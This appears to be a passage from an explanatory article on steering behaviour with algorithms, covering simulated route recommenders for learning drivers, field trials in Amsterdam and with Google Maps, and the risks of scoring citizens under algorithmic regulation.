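Adding signals can never reduce this potential, because the old rows remain. If each new row has some chance of favouring a given route, enough rows will make that route available. For example, if each row has a 10% chance, the probability that no row favours the route is 73% with three rows but only about 0.006% with 93. The argument assumes that new rows start out varied, and it applies only to what the recommender can trigger at one moment, not to whether it can keep the drivers there.

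Recommendations also have to change over time. A driver who always gets the same signal uses only one row and learns exactly as if there were no signals, even if other drivers get different signals.

The researchers simulated 100 to 900 drivers over 10,000 rounds, with 3 to 93 signals, and repeated each setting 40 times. The drivers experimented less as the rounds went on. With 93 signals, the recommender brought average travel time very close to the optimum of 1.5. With three, average travel time was about the same as with no recommendations. Signals chosen at random gave the worst results, worse even than no recommendations.

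The recommender in these runs knew every entry in every driver's table, as well as the best division of traffic. Carissimo and colleagues call this assumption "God-like" and say it will not hold in practice. The results depend just as much on the drivers being simple learners, and they suspect that signals could not steer learners who are guaranteed to find their best route eventually. A steered driver who understood this scheme would take the shortcut, unlike the obedient driver in the accident example, who loses nothing by understanding the scheme there.

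Shortening trips as much as possible also made the advice less trustworthy. In other simulations, the three signals were the names of the three routes, so drivers could either follow the advice or ignore it. The recommender that achieved the shortest trips often named a route that, by its own calculations, the driver wouldn't take. Another version, whenever possible, named the route the driver would take, but it shortened trips less in most conditions. The researchers also point out that the same method could serve a worse goal than short trips.

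### Route steering on real roads

Ordinary navigation apps seek each driver's fastest route, which can send many people down the same road. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) finds in simulations that such apps cut emissions in light traffic, but that in heavy traffic the benefit shrinks or disappears once too many drivers use them.

Spreading drivers out may not require much sacrifice at first. If all 100 drivers in the example are on the second road and an operator moves five of them, those five still take 60 minutes, and the other 95 now take 57. Each of the five could save only 2.4 minutes by switching back alone. But the fiftieth driver to move gives up nearly half an hour, and several studies have found that fewer drivers comply when they have to give up more time, as Vosough and Roncoli (2024) note.

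A year-long trial in Amsterdam in 2015 kept drivers' sacrifice small by limiting detours to three minutes. The trial's app, described in *Evaluation results of the Amsterdam, Netherlands, practical trial with in-car travel* (Wilmink, Jonkers and colleagues, 2017), took account of each route's spare capacity and the advice it had already given to others. Almost 20,000 people used it at least once.

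Drivers followed the advice on about half of the 15,577 everyday trips that the researchers could evaluate, and followed it exactly on about a fifth. Some would have taken the same route anyway, so the advice changed fewer trips than that. Still, 41% of frequent users said the app usually led them to take a different route from the one they had planned.

The researchers could not detect any effect on traffic because too few drivers were using the app on any one road and congestion was rising as the Dutch economy recovered. They then used a traffic model, which predicted 2.4% to 3.4% less delay if a tenth of drivers used such advice and 21% to 31% less if nine-tenths did. For these predictions, they assumed that all of these drivers would follow the advice, which the trial gives little reason to expect.

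An operator can allow for drivers who ignore its advice if their behavior is predictable. If half of the 100 drivers ignore the advice and take the second road, telling everyone to take the first produces the even split. *Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) simulates a system that learns how likely drivers are to comply. Average travel time came within 2% of what perfect compliance would give. This approach depends on compliance staying stable, but drivers who noticed that the app always sent them the slow way might stop following its advice.

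The best field evidence comes from a six-month Google Maps experiment in ten large American cities, reported in *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026). In each city, Google chose about 100 congested stretches of road and set its software to favour other routes with similar travel times. It switched this change on and off for the whole city on different days. Unlike a small A/B test, this design captures how drivers affect one another, including those who don't use the app.

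Google changed its recommendation for under 2% of the trips it observed. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen stretches. Across all the roads affected, including those that took the extra traffic, they rose by about 0.35%, and by 0.5% at busy times. A driver with a 30-minute trip entirely on affected roads would save about six seconds. One person would hardly notice that, but Google estimates savings of thousands of tonnes of carbon dioxide per city per year.

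Arora and Kreidieh do not report how many drivers followed the altered routes. Because the experiment switched from one day to the next, it also can't show what happens once people get used to faster roads and perhaps drive more. But it shifted the behaviour of a real population towards a goal its members weren't individually pursuing, without paying or deceiving them. The goal was easy to measure, and nobody had to give up much.

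### From drivers to citizens

The publisher and investor Tim O'Reilly proposed in 2013 that governments should regulate in a similar way, by defining an outcome, measuring it continuously and adjusting the rules when the measurements fell short. His model was the ride-hailing company Uber, which reduces the need for inspectors by having passengers rate drivers and dropping those with poor ratings. Cristianini and Scantamburlo call this algorithmic regulation. They use the term for scoring individuals and automatically rewarding or penalising them, so that people improve their behaviour to raise their score.

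There is decent evidence that scores change behaviour. Credit scores affect how people borrow, and universities have reorganised admissions and spending to climb the rankings. But the changes are often ones nobody wanted. Some universities hired "ranking managers", and Uber drivers who risk losing access to the app if their rating falls below 4.6 stars may put up with abusive passengers for fear of a bad review. People learn to produce what is measured, such as ratings or comments, which are only proxies for good service or meaningful interaction.

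The Chinese county of Suining tried scoring its residents directly. It gave each resident 1,000 points, took away 50 for a drunk-driving conviction and 35 for having a child without permission, and sorted people into classes from A to D. Those in class A had better access to jobs. The county dropped the classes after criticism in state media. Cristianini and Scantamburlo do not count China's national system as a case of what O'Reilly proposed because, at the time of their article, it used blacklists rather than a score, and people rather than software decided on the penalties.

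Cristianini and Scantamburlo warn that scores can create feedback loops, particularly if they depend partly on the scores of a person's friends. Suppose a score is 80% conduct and 20% the average score of one's friends. Someone whose conduct rates 50 and whose friends average 90 scores 58. The friends can raise their own scores by dropping this person. If the remaining friends average 50, the person's score falls to 50, even though the person's conduct has not changed. Combining many scores into one would make such effects harder to foresee, so they think several separate systems might be safer.

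Publishing the formula would help people game it, and keeping it secret would prevent them from working out how to do better. Either way, whoever sets the formula gains power over everyone it scores. People might also come to judge themselves and others by their scores. Cristianini and Scantamburlo doubt that individual incentives can replace a sense of obligation to the community, even when the incentives promote a common good.

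Cristianini and Scantamburlo mostly argue rather than measure, and they say their purpose is to raise questions. Their examples come mainly from companies that people can in principle leave, so they are an uncertain guide to what a state could do. This difference probably makes the warnings stronger. A bored ESP player can close the window and a driver can ignore the app, but when employers, landlords and lenders all ask for a score, refusing to have one puts a person at a disadvantage, which grows as more people join. Cristianini and Scantamburlo call this "gravitational pull", and think it could draw a society into algorithmic regulation that nobody ever voted for.
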